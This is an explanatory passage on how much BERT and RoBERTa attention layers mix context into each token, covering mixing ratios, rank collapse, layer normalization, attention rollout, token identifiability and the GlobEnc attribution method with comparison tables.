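Averaged over layers, the expansion rate is 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. Both maps shrink vectors, but not nearly enough to explain the measured ratios. If the context were 0.88 times as long as the token's own term, the ratio would be $0.88 / 1.88$, or 47%. The table below uses the published averages to repeat this calculation for every model. The third column is the ratio that the expansion rate alone would produce. The last column is the factor by which the context must shrink further to give the measured ratio, for example $0.29 / 0.88 = 0.33$ in BERT-base.

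| Model | Expansion rate | Ratio from expansion alone | Measured ratio before LN1 | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 1.86 | 65% | 37.8% | 0.33 |
| BERT-mini | 1.24 | 55% | 27.2% | 0.30 |
| BERT-small | 1.31 | 57% | 29.6% | 0.32 |
| BERT-medium | 0.87 | 47% | 20.9% | 0.30 |
| BERT-base | 0.88 | 47% | 22.3% | 0.33 |
| BERT-large | 0.80 | 44% | 19.1% | 0.30 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.30 | 57% | 19.6% | 0.19 |
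| RoBERTa-large | 0.94 | 48% | 19.8% | 0.26 |

The calculation is rough because it treats averages over tokens and layers as if they described a single token. Even so, the expansion rates of the six BERTs differ by more than a factor of two, while the remaining factor stays between 0.30 and 0.33. The expansion rate therefore accounts quite well for why small BERTs mix more than large ones, which is what Kobayashi's group used it to explain. It doesn't account for why mixing is low in all six, where something else cuts the context to about a third of its length.

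RoBERTa-base is the clearest evidence that shrinkage is not the whole cause. Its map expands vectors in every layer, by factors between 1.10 and 1.49, but its full mixing ratio is 16.2%, lower than that of any BERT except BERT-large. BERT-small expands vectors by almost the same factor (1.31) and has a ratio of 27.2%. The paper's discussion mentions that the smaller BERTs expand vectors but does not cover RoBERTa-base.

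However, the expansion rate describes the map's effect on random vectors, and a transformer's vectors aren't random. Kobayashi and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that the vectors of tokens in the same sentence are much more similar in BERT than they would be by chance. If real vectors lie mostly along directions with small singular values, the map shrinks them even when its expansion rate is above 1. Measuring $\|f(x)\| / \|x\|$ on actual sentences would show whether this happens in RoBERTa-base.

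### Where might the rest of the shrinkage come from?

The second proposed cause is that attention places large weights on short vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 for separators and punctuation. The same holds for the classification token, with a rank correlation of −0.34 between weight and length. Weight placed on short vectors is unavailable for longer ones. If half of the weight in a layer goes to separators whose transformed vectors have almost no length, the attention output is about half as long as it would otherwise have been. In BERT-base, separators receive more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, so this effect could account for a good part of the missing factor. Its actual contribution is unclear, because a rank correlation gives the direction of an effect but not its size.

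Averaging may also help explain why the residual path outweighs attention, though the 2021 analysis doesn't measure its effect separately. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors that point in different directions, so it is shorter than those vectors are on average. For example, a hundred perpendicular vectors of length 1 average to a vector of length 0.1. Vectors within a sentence are similar to each other, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If every pair of unit vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.4, the average of a large number of them has a length of about 0.63. A head that spreads its attention widely will therefore tend to produce a shorter output than one that attends to a single token, even if the value-output map preserves the length of every vector.

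The last cause that Kobayashi's group propose is LN1, whose $\gamma$ may scale down the entries where the context is strong, as in the four-entry example above. The ratio is lower after LN1 than before it in all eight models, by 4.2 points in BERT-large and 3.5 in BERT-base but only 0.1 in RoBERTa-large. LN1 therefore adds a little to the effect of the residual path in some models and almost nothing in others. LN2 comes after LN1 and may rescale the same entries again.

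None of this explains why training arrives at such parameters. In most of the models, the architecture doesn't force the preference for the token's own vector, since training could enlarge the value and output matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues measured only trained models, so their figures don't show whether training lowered the ratio or raised it from an even lower starting point.

### Does masked-word training reward preservation?

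Most of BERT's input tokens during training are the original words of the text. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the model has to reproduce these words, which makes it partly an autoencoder (a network that learns to output its own input). Keeping most of each token's vector is a sensible way to reproduce the word.

However, BERT's training rewards the model only indirectly for reproducing the 85% of tokens that aren't selected for prediction, because the loss counts only the selected 15%. The procedure masks most of the selected tokens, but it replaces 10% of them with random words and leaves another 10% unchanged. The model can't distinguish an unchanged selected word from one that wasn't selected, so it has to be ready to reproduce any visible word that fits its context and to correct any that doesn't.

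If this is right, mask tokens should preserve less than other tokens, because their own vectors don't help find the missing word. They do preserve less, as the 19–30% in the middle and late layers shows, but the difference is modest, perhaps partly because all positions in a layer share the same value matrix, output matrix and $\gamma$. Training can't change these parameters to lengthen the context for mask tokens without lengthening it for all other tokens. The attention pattern, however, can differ from token to token.

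Masked-word training can't be the only reason for a strong residual path, though. *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance* (2026) applies the same mixing ratio to recommender systems in which each item in a user's history can draw only on earlier items. The residual path dominates there too, even though these systems predict the next item rather than reproduce the current one. The paper links this dominance to the systems' heavy reliance on the last item.

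### Attention without residual connections makes all tokens alike

A second reason to preserve each token's vector is that attention on its own evens out the differences between tokens. Each layer replaces every token's vector with an average over the sentence, and after enough layers all tokens could end up with the same vector. The mask token and "pictures" would then be indistinguishable, and the model couldn't predict different words at different positions. This is called rank collapse, because the matrix whose rows are the tokens' vectors approaches a matrix of rank one, in which all rows are identical.

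Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this happens extremely fast under certain conditions. They measure how far the tokens are from being identical by subtracting from every row of $X$ the single vector $x$ that fits all rows best:

$$\text{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and "res" stands for what is left over, which has nothing to do with residual connections. The theorem concerns a network of $L$ attention layers with $H$ heads each, and with neither residual connections nor feed-forward networks. Let $W_{QK}$ be the product of a head's query and key matrices, let $W$ be the product of its value and output matrices, and suppose that $\|W_{QK}\|_1 \|W\|_{1,\infty} \leq \beta$ for every head in every layer. Then the output $\text{SAN}(X)$ satisfies

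$$\|\text{res}(\text{SAN}(X))\|_{1,\infty} \;\leq\; \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L - 1}{2}} \|\text{res}(X)\|_{1,\infty}^{\,3^L}$$

where $d_{qk}$ is the length of the queries and keys and $\|A\|_{1,\infty} = \sqrt{\|A\|_1 \|A\|_\infty}$ combines two standard measures of a matrix's size.

The formula comes from applying one step $L$ times. If $c$ is the fraction in brackets and $r$ is the size of the differences between tokens, each layer turns $r$ into at most $c\,r^3$. With $c = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three.

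The cube arises because attention computes its weights from products of queries and keys. Any part of the scores that is constant across a row drops out of the softmax, and any part that depends only on the key gives every token the same weights. One token's weights therefore differ from another's only through a product of two differences between tokens, which is of order $r^2$. If all tokens had the same weights, they would all receive the same average. So the differences that survive a layer come from slightly different weights (order $r^2$) applied to slightly different vectors (order $r$), which gives $r^3$. Averaging with fixed weights would shrink the differences by only a constant factor per layer, but in attention the weights also become more alike as the tokens do.

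The guarantee holds only if $c\,r^2$ is below 1 at the start, which requires small weight matrices or tokens that are already similar. Dong and colleagues state it for $4\beta H < \sqrt{d_{qk}}$ and inputs with small differences. Otherwise, the bound grows with depth and doesn't rule anything out. BERT doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions because it has residual connections, feed-forward networks and layer normalization.

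Dong's group therefore also tested real architectures, running BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies, before and after training. Without residual connections, the tokens quickly became nearly identical in all three models, and keeping the feed-forward networks didn't seem to help. The group cautions against reading much into the feed-forward result, because a trained model's feed-forward networks receive very unfamiliar input once the residual connections are gone. They expect that retraining would slow the collapse.

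### What about layer normalization?

Collapse is gradual. It depends on whether small differences between tokens keep shrinking from layer to layer, which layer normalization can affect. Dong and colleagues concluded that normalization plays no part in preventing collapse, since rescaling can't raise the rank of a matrix, but their argument covers only a single step.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that it can. Their simplest case has two tokens, two dimensions and no residual connection. The first token attends only to itself, while the second divides its attention equally between the two. The value matrix leaves the first entry of a vector alone and adds a multiple of it to the second entry. Take 2 as the multiple, and start the tokens at $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. One layer then does the following to the second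 token:

1. Attention averages the two vectors, which gives $(-0.25, 0.07)$.
2. The value matrix turns this into $(-0.25, -0.43)$, exactly half of the second token's old vector.
3. Normalization, which Wu's group simplify to scaling every vector to length 1, restores $(-0.5, -0.87)$.

The first token also stays where it is, so the two remain different however many layers follow. Without step 3, the second token would move towards $(0, 1)$ and become identical to the first.

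Layer normalization can prevent collapse, but not reliably, and its effect depends on the value matrix. Wu and colleagues prove that with orthogonal value matrices, which preserve length, collapse still occurs under normalization if the starting vectors meet certain conditions. In their simulations, relatively few starting points led to arrangements in which tokens stayed apart.

The removal test was repeated on BERT with 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. In randomly initialized models, adding layer normalization to pure attention was enough to keep the differences between tokens from vanishing. In pre-trained models, it helped only in combination with other components. Residual connections without normalization made the differences unstable in deeper layers, whereas the complete model kept them fairly steady. BERT's ability to keep tokens distinct therefore seems to come from the combination of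 components rather than from the residual path alone.

### Does avoiding collapse require a ratio as low as 19%?

Avoiding rank collapse is a reason to have a residual path, but it doesn't determine how strong the path should be. Dong and colleagues prove only that a network with residual connections *can* avoid collapse at any depth. Their example sets all value matrices to zero, so every layer passes its input on unchanged. That network keeps its tokens distinct and has a mixing ratio of 0%, but it is useless for any task that needs context.

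Another experiment by Dong's group bears more directly on how the residual path and attention work together. With residual connections, the output of a network of attention layers is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. The group trained small six-layer transformers on three tasks: memorizing random labels for sentences, sorting letters, and finding which points lie on the boundary of a set. They then computed the output using only paths of a given length. Paths through a single head, which skip the other five layers, reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Long paths did little better than guessing, and the path that skips every layer contained nothing useful about the task. In these models, most of the useful context enters through one or a few attention steps and travels the rest of the way along the residual path.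 One would expect such a network to make small additions to a well-preserved vector, though BERT is larger than these models and learned a different task.

Later theoretical work treats the strength of the residual path as a design choice. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) multiplies the path by an adjustable factor and derives conditions on that factor that prevent rank collapse, in which the tokens become alike. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), the right strength depends on the scale of the initial weights. Rank collapse occurs when the residual path is too weak, while query and key weights that are too large cause entropy collapse, in which each token attends almost entirely to one other token. Both results concern how to avoid these failures in theory or at the start of training, and neither predicts the residual path's share relative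 to attention in a trained BERT.

Transformers don't strictly need the residual path. He et al. (2023) trained transformers without residual connections after modifying self-attention so that token representations wouldn't collapse, and *Cutting the Skip* (2025) pursues the same goal without changing the standard attention block. If such models work well, a ratio near 19% reflects how BERT and RoBERTa in particular were built and trained, and a transformer could in principle mix far more context in each layer.

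## Does little mixing in each layer mean that a token keeps its identity to the last layer?

The mixing ratio of 19% in BERT-base is an average for single attention blocks, and a token passes through twelve of them, so small additions of context can accumulate. Whether the token keeps its identity also depends on how that is defined. Measurements on BERT suggest that each layer changes a token's vector only a little and that the input token can still be recognized from its last-layer vector, but most of that vector seems to come from other tokens.

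### Rollout and its fixed half

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout, a widely used way to trace tokens through several layers. Rollout gives each layer a matrix $A$, in which row $i$ lists the shares that token $i$'s new vector draws from each position in the layer below. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the amount of an input token that arrives by that path, and adding up all the paths gives the total. Matrix multiplication does both at once:

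$$\tilde{A}^{(1)} = A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Row $i$ of $\tilde{A}^{(l)}$ is the estimated share of every input token in token $i$'s vector after layer $l$.

To include the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema average the attention weights over heads into a matrix $W$ and write the layer's output as $V + WV$, where the rows of $V$ are the tokens' vectors. This equals $(W + I)V$, with $I$ for the identity matrix. The rows of $W + I$ add up to two, so dividing by two turns them back into shares:

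$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

The equal split comes from this division, not from a measurement. The derivation applies the attention weights directly to the tokens' vectors and leaves out the value and output matrices and the lengths of the vectors. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls the equal split an unjustified assumption. In BERT-base, assuming it more than doubles the measured share of context.

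Rollout still did better than raw attention weights in Abnar and Zuidema's tests. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, then replaced the input words one at a time with a placeholder to see how much each word affected the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation between these effects and the scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model built from DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, they compared the scores with gradients, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. These tests support multiplying the layers together, but not the half in particular, because they didn't compare it with other proportions.

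### Two layers and three tokens

An example input contains only "pictures", "Martha" and the mask token. In layer 1, "Martha" attends mostly to "pictures", and in layer 2 the mask attends mostly to "Martha". Each row below gives one token's attention weights.

| Layer and attending token | on "pictures" | on "Martha" | on the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "pictures" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, "Martha" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
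| Layer 1, the mask | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, the mask | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The fixed half cuts every weight in two and adds 0.5 to the token's weight on itself. In layer 1, the shares of "pictures" in the three vectors become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. In layer 2, the mask's row becomes $(0.05, 0.4, 0.55)$. The share of "pictures" in the mask's vector after both layers is therefore

$$0.05 \times 0.6 \;+\; 0.4 \times 0.4 \;+\; 0.55 \times 0.1 \;=\; 0.245$$

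The largest term is the route through "Martha", which received information from "pictures" in layer 1 and passed it to the mask in layer 2. The last term is the information the mask received directly from "pictures" in layer 1 and kept.

Repeating the calculation with other residual shares gives quite different pictures of the same attention weights:

| Share assigned to the residual path | "pictures" | "Martha" | the mask |
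|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.5 | 24.5% | 40.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.8 | 7.5% | 23.2% | 69.3% |

Without a residual path, "pictures" contributes most to the mask's vector. With a residual share of 0.5 or 0.8, "Martha" contributes more than "pictures". The main route from "pictures" uses attention in both layers, so a stronger residual path weakens it twice. "Martha" can reach the mask through attention in one layer and the residual path in the other. The residual share thus affects which other token looks most important, which it couldn't do within a single layer.

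### How small shares compound

Suppose that 81% of a token's vector stays in place at each of BERT-base's twelve layers, in line with the average mixing ratio. The route that never leaves the token's position then carries

$$0.81^{12} \approx 0.08, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad 0.5^{12} \approx 0.0002$$

for a fixed half. That is 8% against 0.02%. Either way, most of the final vector arrives by some other route, but the direct trace of the original token is more than 300 times as strong with the measured share.

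Rollout's fixed weight of one half for the residual connection may also explain why Abnar and Zuidema saw the residual connections "fade away" in the higher layers of their rollout maps. After six layers, the path through the residual connections alone has a weight of only $0.5^6$, or 1.6%. Rollout would show this fading in almost any six-layer model whose tokens attend mostly to one another, regardless of how the vectors changed.

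The 8% leaves out information that moves to another position and later returns. How much this adds depends on how concentrated the mixing is. If two tokens exchange information only with each other, each supplies about half of its own vector after twelve layers. If the other 19% instead comes evenly from all 121 other tokens in a sequence of 122, the token's total share is 8.5%, so returning information adds little. Every other token then has a share of less than 0.8%, so the original token supplies less than a tenth of its final vector, but still eleven times as much as any other token.

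A more serious problem is that the mixing ratio measures the summed context, while each row of a rollout matrix needs a separate share for every token. Suppose again that the context consists of 121 equally long vectors at right angles to one another, whose lengths add up to 11 times the length of their sum. The token's own contribution, 4.3 times as long as that sum, would then have a share of $4.3 / (4.3 + 11)$, or 28%, instead of 81%, and twelve layers at 28% would leave practically nothing on the direct route. The calculation also ignores the feed-forward networks. The 8% therefore illustrates how fast small shares compound, but it isn't an estimate of how much of a word survives in BERT.

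### The residual path also carries context

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the residual path dominates the mixing ratio even though the vector it carries already contains context from earlier layers. If each layer preserves 81% of its input vector, about 28% of the vector entering layer 7 has stayed at its position since the input ($0.81^6$), so most of what layer 7 preserves could be context rather than the original word.

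The ratio that Kobayashi and colleagues measured still describes a single layer correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat the vector entering a later layer as the input token. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* instead proposes value zeroing, which leaves the residual path intact and measures only how a token's output changes when another token's value vectors are removed.

### Do single layers change the vectors much?

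Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, ran BERT-base on 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase dataset. In one experiment, they took each token's vector after a layer and found the closest of the vectors that had entered that layer for the same input. Even without a learned transformation, the closest vector usually belonged to the same token. Matching by angle worked better than matching by distance, so a layer seems to change a vector's direction less than its length.

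This agrees with a low mixing ratio, but a vector can pass the test even after changing a lot, as long as it stays closer to its original value than to its neighbours. Matching became harder in later layers, even though the mixing ratio tends to be lower there. The test covers the whole encoder layer and the ratio covers only the attention block, so the feed-forward networks may explain some of the difference. Brunner's group suspect that BERT's second training task changed the last layers, because that task uses only the classification token at the end.

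### Where does the last-layer vector come from?

Brunner's group also measured how much each input token contributes to a later vector, with a method they call hidden token attribution. Write $x_j^{(0)}$ for the input embedding of token $j$ and $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$. The contribution of $j$ to $i$ is

$$c_{i \leftarrow j}^{(l)} = \frac{\big\|\partial x_i^{(l)} / \partial x_j^{(0)}\big\|}{\sum_k \big\|\partial x_i^{(l)} / \partial x_k^{(0)}\big\|}$$

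The derivative in the numerator measures how much token $i$'s vector moves when token $j$'s embedding changes slightly. Dividing by the total turns these sensitivities into shares. Unlike rollout, this measure follows the actual computation through every part of the encoder layers, including the feed-forward networks.

| After layer | Median contribution of the token itself | Tokens to which another token contributes more |
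|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By this measure, the original token contributes 10.7% of the typical last-layer vector, and other tokens contribute the rest. The original token is still the largest single contributor in 70% of cases. Its share is well above the roughly 2% that each token would contribute if the 50 to 60 tokens in a typical input contributed equally. Most of the remaining contributions come from nearby words, although distant words contribute more in later layers than in early ones.

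The 30.6% after a single layer looks hard to reconcile with a mixing ratio that gives the token itself around 80%. Much of the gap could come from the denominators, because hidden token attribution adds up the sizes of the other tokens' contributions separately, as a rollout row would. Repeating the earlier calculation with 57 other tokens instead of 121 gives the token itself 36%. That isn't far from 30.6%, although the calculation crudely assumes equal contributions at right angles.

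The exact percentages deserve some caution, because a gradient doesn't account for the size of the input vector and describes only the effect of small changes. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also found gradient scores unreliable for single layers. But its tests traced gradients from the final prediction back to each layer, while Brunner's gradients run from a layer's vector back to the input. The tests therefore don't directly show that hidden token attribution is unreliable.

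### How similar is a word to itself in different sentences?

If a vector came almost entirely from the input token, the same word would have nearly the same vector in every sentence. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested this on BERT-base and two other models, using words that occur in at least five different contexts. Ethayarajh measured self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences, which is 1 if context makes no difference. Ethayarajh then subtracted the average similarity between random words, because BERT's vectors all point in somewhat similar directions.

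Self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, so context increasingly changes the vectors. Two occurrences of the same word were still more similar than two random words. Function words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest self-similarities, even though they don't have many different senses. This suggests that the vectors vary with the surrounding words, and not only with the sense in which a word is used.

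Ethayarajh's best-known figure is that a static embedding, meaning one fixed vector per word, explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors in any layer. The calculation probably measures variance around the word's average vector. If so, the 5% describes how the word's occurrences differ and leaves out everything they have in common, so it doesn't mean that less than 5% of the vector is about the word. In GPT-2, random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8. For vectors of similar length, a single direction should then account for at least 60% of their total squared length. Yet Ethayarajh reports only about 30% for occurrences of the same word, before subtracting any baseline. Measuring variance around the average would explain why this figure is so low.

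BERT's last layer still contains a good deal of information about the word itself, though less than the first. Ethayarajh condensed each word's vectors from different contexts into one vector per layer, then compared the similarities between these vectors with human judgements of word similarity in the SimLex-999 benchmark. The correlation was 0.315 for layer 1 and 0.233 for layer 12, the last layer, compared with 0.194 for GloVe, a standard set of static embeddings.

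*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) also finds that the original embedding becomes a smaller part of the vector in GPT-2 Medium, a left-to-right model. The token embedding has a constant length of about 3.1, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The two parts point in partly opposite directions (a cosine of about −0.35), which the paper interprets as context overwriting the token's identity. But if the contextual part is everything added after the embedding, it also includes what the feed-forward networks compute from the token itself.

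### Can one still tell which token it was?

To test this in BERT-base, Brunner's group trained a linear map to recover a token's input embedding from its vector at a later layer. They counted a success when the result was closer to the correct embedding than to any other embedding in the same input, and they call the success rate token identifiability. Even at the last layer, it was 93% on sentences not used to train the map. Without a learned map, the vectors stayed close to their input embeddings up to layer 4, after which the success rate fell steadily.

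A token keeps its identity to the last layer, but the way it is encoded changes. A map trained on layer 1 to identify tokens from their hidden vectors recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens in layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% there and an even higher share in most earlier layers.

At the last layer, another token contributes more than the original token to 30% of vectors, but the linear map misidentifies only 7% of tokens. The map therefore recognizes at least 23% of tokens even though another token has contributed more to their vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that high identifiability is consistent with little mixing in each layer, but it is also consistent with a lot of mixing over twelve layers.

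The 93% recovery rate is less impressive than it may seem, because the map only has to pick the right token from the few dozen in the same input, not from BERT's whole vocabulary. BERT's input embeddings also include the token's position, so the map could sometimes succeed by recovering the position instead of the word. Brunner's group think this can't be the whole explanation, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3. They also found it much harder to recover neighbouring tokens from a vector than the token itself, especially at greater distances and in deeper layers.

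Later experiments on BERT support the same conclusion. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained classifiers to identify a word's dictionary form from its vectors in BERT and several newer models. The classifiers did this well in early layers and less well in later ones. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 0.6–0.9 from the full vectors but only 0.2–0.4 from the output of attention alone. This suggests that the residual path carries much of the information about the word, although the full vectors also contain the output of the feed-forward networks.

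Small differences between input tokens don't necessarily fade, either. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaced tokens in 500 inputs to BERT with very similar ones and compared the vectors before and after the replacement. The average difference grew at every layer except the last. The comparison covers the whole sentence, so some of this growth may come from the change spreading to other positions.

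### The model can rebuild a token from its context

A token that can be identified in the last layer may not have been identifiable in every earlier layer. BERT is trained to predict words from their surroundings, so its last layers might restore information about a word that earlier layers had lost. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) found signs of this in small masked-word models with six layers and 512-dimensional vectors. They trained other models with the same data and starting parameters to translate or to predict the next word, so that only the training task differed.

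"The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer" (Voita et al., 2019) estimated how much a vector in each layer reveals about its input token. The study collected 5 million vectors belonging to the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and calculated how well a vector's cluster predicts the token. In the next-word model, this information decreased from layer to layer, since the current word's identity becomes less and less useful for predicting the next word. The translation model lost much less of it. In the masked-word model, the information first decreased, then increased again in the top two layers.

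A layer that processed each position on its own couldn't restore information that a vector had lost, so Voita and colleagues concluded that the extra information comes from other tokens. The clusters are a coarse measure, though, and may miss information that is still present but no longer prominent. Part of the recovery could therefore be the model making the token's identity prominent again. A second test, which checked whether a vector's nearest neighbours belong to the same word or to one easily confused with it (such as "was" for "is"), gave a similar curve but has the same limitation.

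Tokens that the researchers had replaced with random words provide clearer evidence. As these tokens moved up through the masked-word model, their vectors contained less information about the random word and more about the original, which the model must have inferred from the surrounding words. For a word that wasn't replaced, the input and the correct prediction are the same, so it's hard to tell at the last layer how much the model preserved and how much it predicted. Voita's models were much smaller than BERT-base, and Brunner's group found no similar recovery in BERT, where identifiability declined with depth. But a linear map can find a token's identity even when it makes up only a small part of the vector, so the group's test could easily miss a dip followed by a recovery.

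For left-to-right models, recent work shows that one can recover the input exactly even after many layers of mixing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors. It then reconstructs prompts from left to right by trying candidate tokens at each position until the resulting vector matches. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attempts the same from the last layer and says that only one input fits, so the difficulty is finding it efficiently. The 2025 proof doesn't depend on the original token making up a large share of its vector. Even a vector that consists almost entirely of context can differ slightly for every possible input token, and someone with an exact copy of the model can use that slight difference to identify the token.

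## What does layer normalization change, and why does GlobEnc count both of them?

Tracing tokens through several layers with measured shares, rather than an assumed half, requires a matrix for each encoder layer that runs from the layer's input to its output. The contribution vectors of Kobayashi's group stop at LN1, but the feed-forward network, a second residual connection and LN2 lie between LN1 and the next layer's attention. In 2022, Modarressi and colleagues published GlobEnc, which carries the contribution vectors through LN2 and joins the layers with rollout. In their tests, the scores were best when both normalizations were counted and very poor when only LN1 was.

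### GlobEnc step by step

GlobEnc does the following in each layer:

1. Compute the contribution vectors after LN1, $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j}$, leaving out the bias $\beta$.
2. Run the feed-forward network as usual and add the second residual connection. This gives $u_i = \text{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i) + \tilde{x}_i$, the vector that enters LN2. Record its standard deviation, $s(u_i)$.
3. Send each contribution vector along the second residual path and through LN2, with the recorded standard deviation as the divisor:

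$$\hat{x}_{i \leftarrow j} \approx \frac{\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j} - m(\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j})}{s(u_i)} \odot \gamma_2$$

4. Take the length of each $\hat{x}_{i \leftarrow j}$, which gives an $n \times n$ matrix for the layer.

Here $\gamma_2$ is the $\gamma$ of LN2, and $\gamma_1$ is that of LN1. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of successive layers. It doesn't need to give the residual connection a fixed weight of one half, because the diagonal of each matrix already includes the contribution of the residual paths.

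Step 3 is approximate because it leaves out the output of the feed-forward network, whose nonlinearity can't be distributed over a sum. The network affects the result only through $s(u_i)$. Like LN1's divisor, $s(u_i)$ can't reorder the tokens within a row, but it can matter in rollout, where a row with larger entries passes on more. Rescaling every row to add up to one before multiplying would cancel $s(u_i)$ and remove this remaining effect.

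Apart from the subtraction of means, which usually removes very little, the two normalizations together multiply entry $k$ of every contribution vector by $\gamma_{1,k}\,\gamma_{2,k}$. An entry that LN1 enlarges and LN2 shrinks can therefore return to its original size. In the four-entry example, LN1 had $\gamma_1 = (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ and lowered the mixing ratio from 21% to 12%. An LN2 with $\gamma_2 = (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1)$ would halve the other two entries and bring the ratio back to 21%.

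### Which components bring the scores closer to saliency?

Modarressi's group fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a movie review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it determines whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in HateXplain, whether a text is hate speech. The classifier uses only the last-layer vector of the classification token, so that token's row in the rollout matrix estimates how much each input token contributes to the decision.

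The group compared this row with gradient-times-input saliency, a common estimate of how much a prediction depends on each token:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left\| \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial e_i} \odot e_i \right\|$$

Here $e_i$ is the input embedding of token $i$ and $y_c$ is the model's score for the correct class. The table gives the rank correlation between the two lists of scores, averaged over the validation examples. A value of 1 means that both lists rank the tokens in the same order. Saliency is itself an estimate, so a high correlation doesn't prove that either method is right.

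| What the layer matrices include | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed half for the residual path | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing ratios | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Attention norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Attention norms, fixed half for the residual path | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms with the measured residual path | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
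| Norms with the residual path and LN1 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms with the residual path, LN1 and LN2 (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Using the measured residual path instead of a fixed half raises the correlation on SST-2 from 0.48 to 0.73. The third row shows how much of such a gain the mixing ratios can provide without vector lengths for individual tokens. For that row, the group removed each token's attention to itself and rescaled its other weights to sum to one. They then multiplied those weights by the token's mixing ratio after both normalizations and put the remainder on the diagonal. Within a layer, the other tokens keep the order that the attention weights give them. The correlation still rises from −0.24 to 0.19 on SST-2 and from 0.13 to 0.53 on HateXplain. Getting the diagonal right helps even when everything else comes from attention weights, but on all three tasks the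 correlation stays well below that of the norms with the residual path.

Nearly all of the residual path's benefit comes from combining layers. On SST-2, using only the layer 12 matrix, attention norms scored 0.40, and adding the residual path or both normalizations gave 0.41. With rollout over all twelve layers, the same three measures scored 0.44, 0.73 and 0.77. This is consistent with the algebra of the residual path, which can change the order of the other tokens only when layers are combined.

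GlobEnc's correlation is already 0.74 at layer 6. Modarressi and colleagues infer that BERT identifies the decisive tokens in its first few layers and makes only small adjustments later. In "a deep and meaningful film", for example, the classification token first draws mostly on itself and then on "meaningful". But rollout may partly explain why the correlation levels off. Each new layer averages the rows of the matrix built up so far, and once the rows are similar, further averaging changes little. The rows do seem to become similar, since in the group's last-layer maps other tokens draw on the same sentiment words as the classification token.

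### Counting LN1 without LN2 makes the scores much worse

LN1 takes the correlation on SST-2 from 0.73 to −0.21, and LN2 brings it back up to 0.77. The results also become less consistent from sentence to sentence with LN1 alone, with a standard deviation of 0.26 instead of 0.13. The group found the same collapse and recovery in BERT-large and in ELECTRA-base, an encoder trained to detect which words in a text another network has replaced:

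| Model and task | Residual path, no normalization | With LN1 | With LN1 and LN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SST-2 | 0.77 | −0.07 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large, HateXplain | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA-base, SST-2 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.64 |
| ELECTRA-base, MNLI | 0.54 | −0.16 | 0.68 |
| ELECTRA-base, HateXplain | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.47 |

Leaving out both normalizations causes a much smaller error than leaving out only LN2. The difference between the first and last columns is 0.03 to 0.14 overall and 0.03 to 0.06 in BERT-base. An analysis that ignores layer normalization therefore does fairly well by this test, and the large error comes from including LN1 but not LN2.

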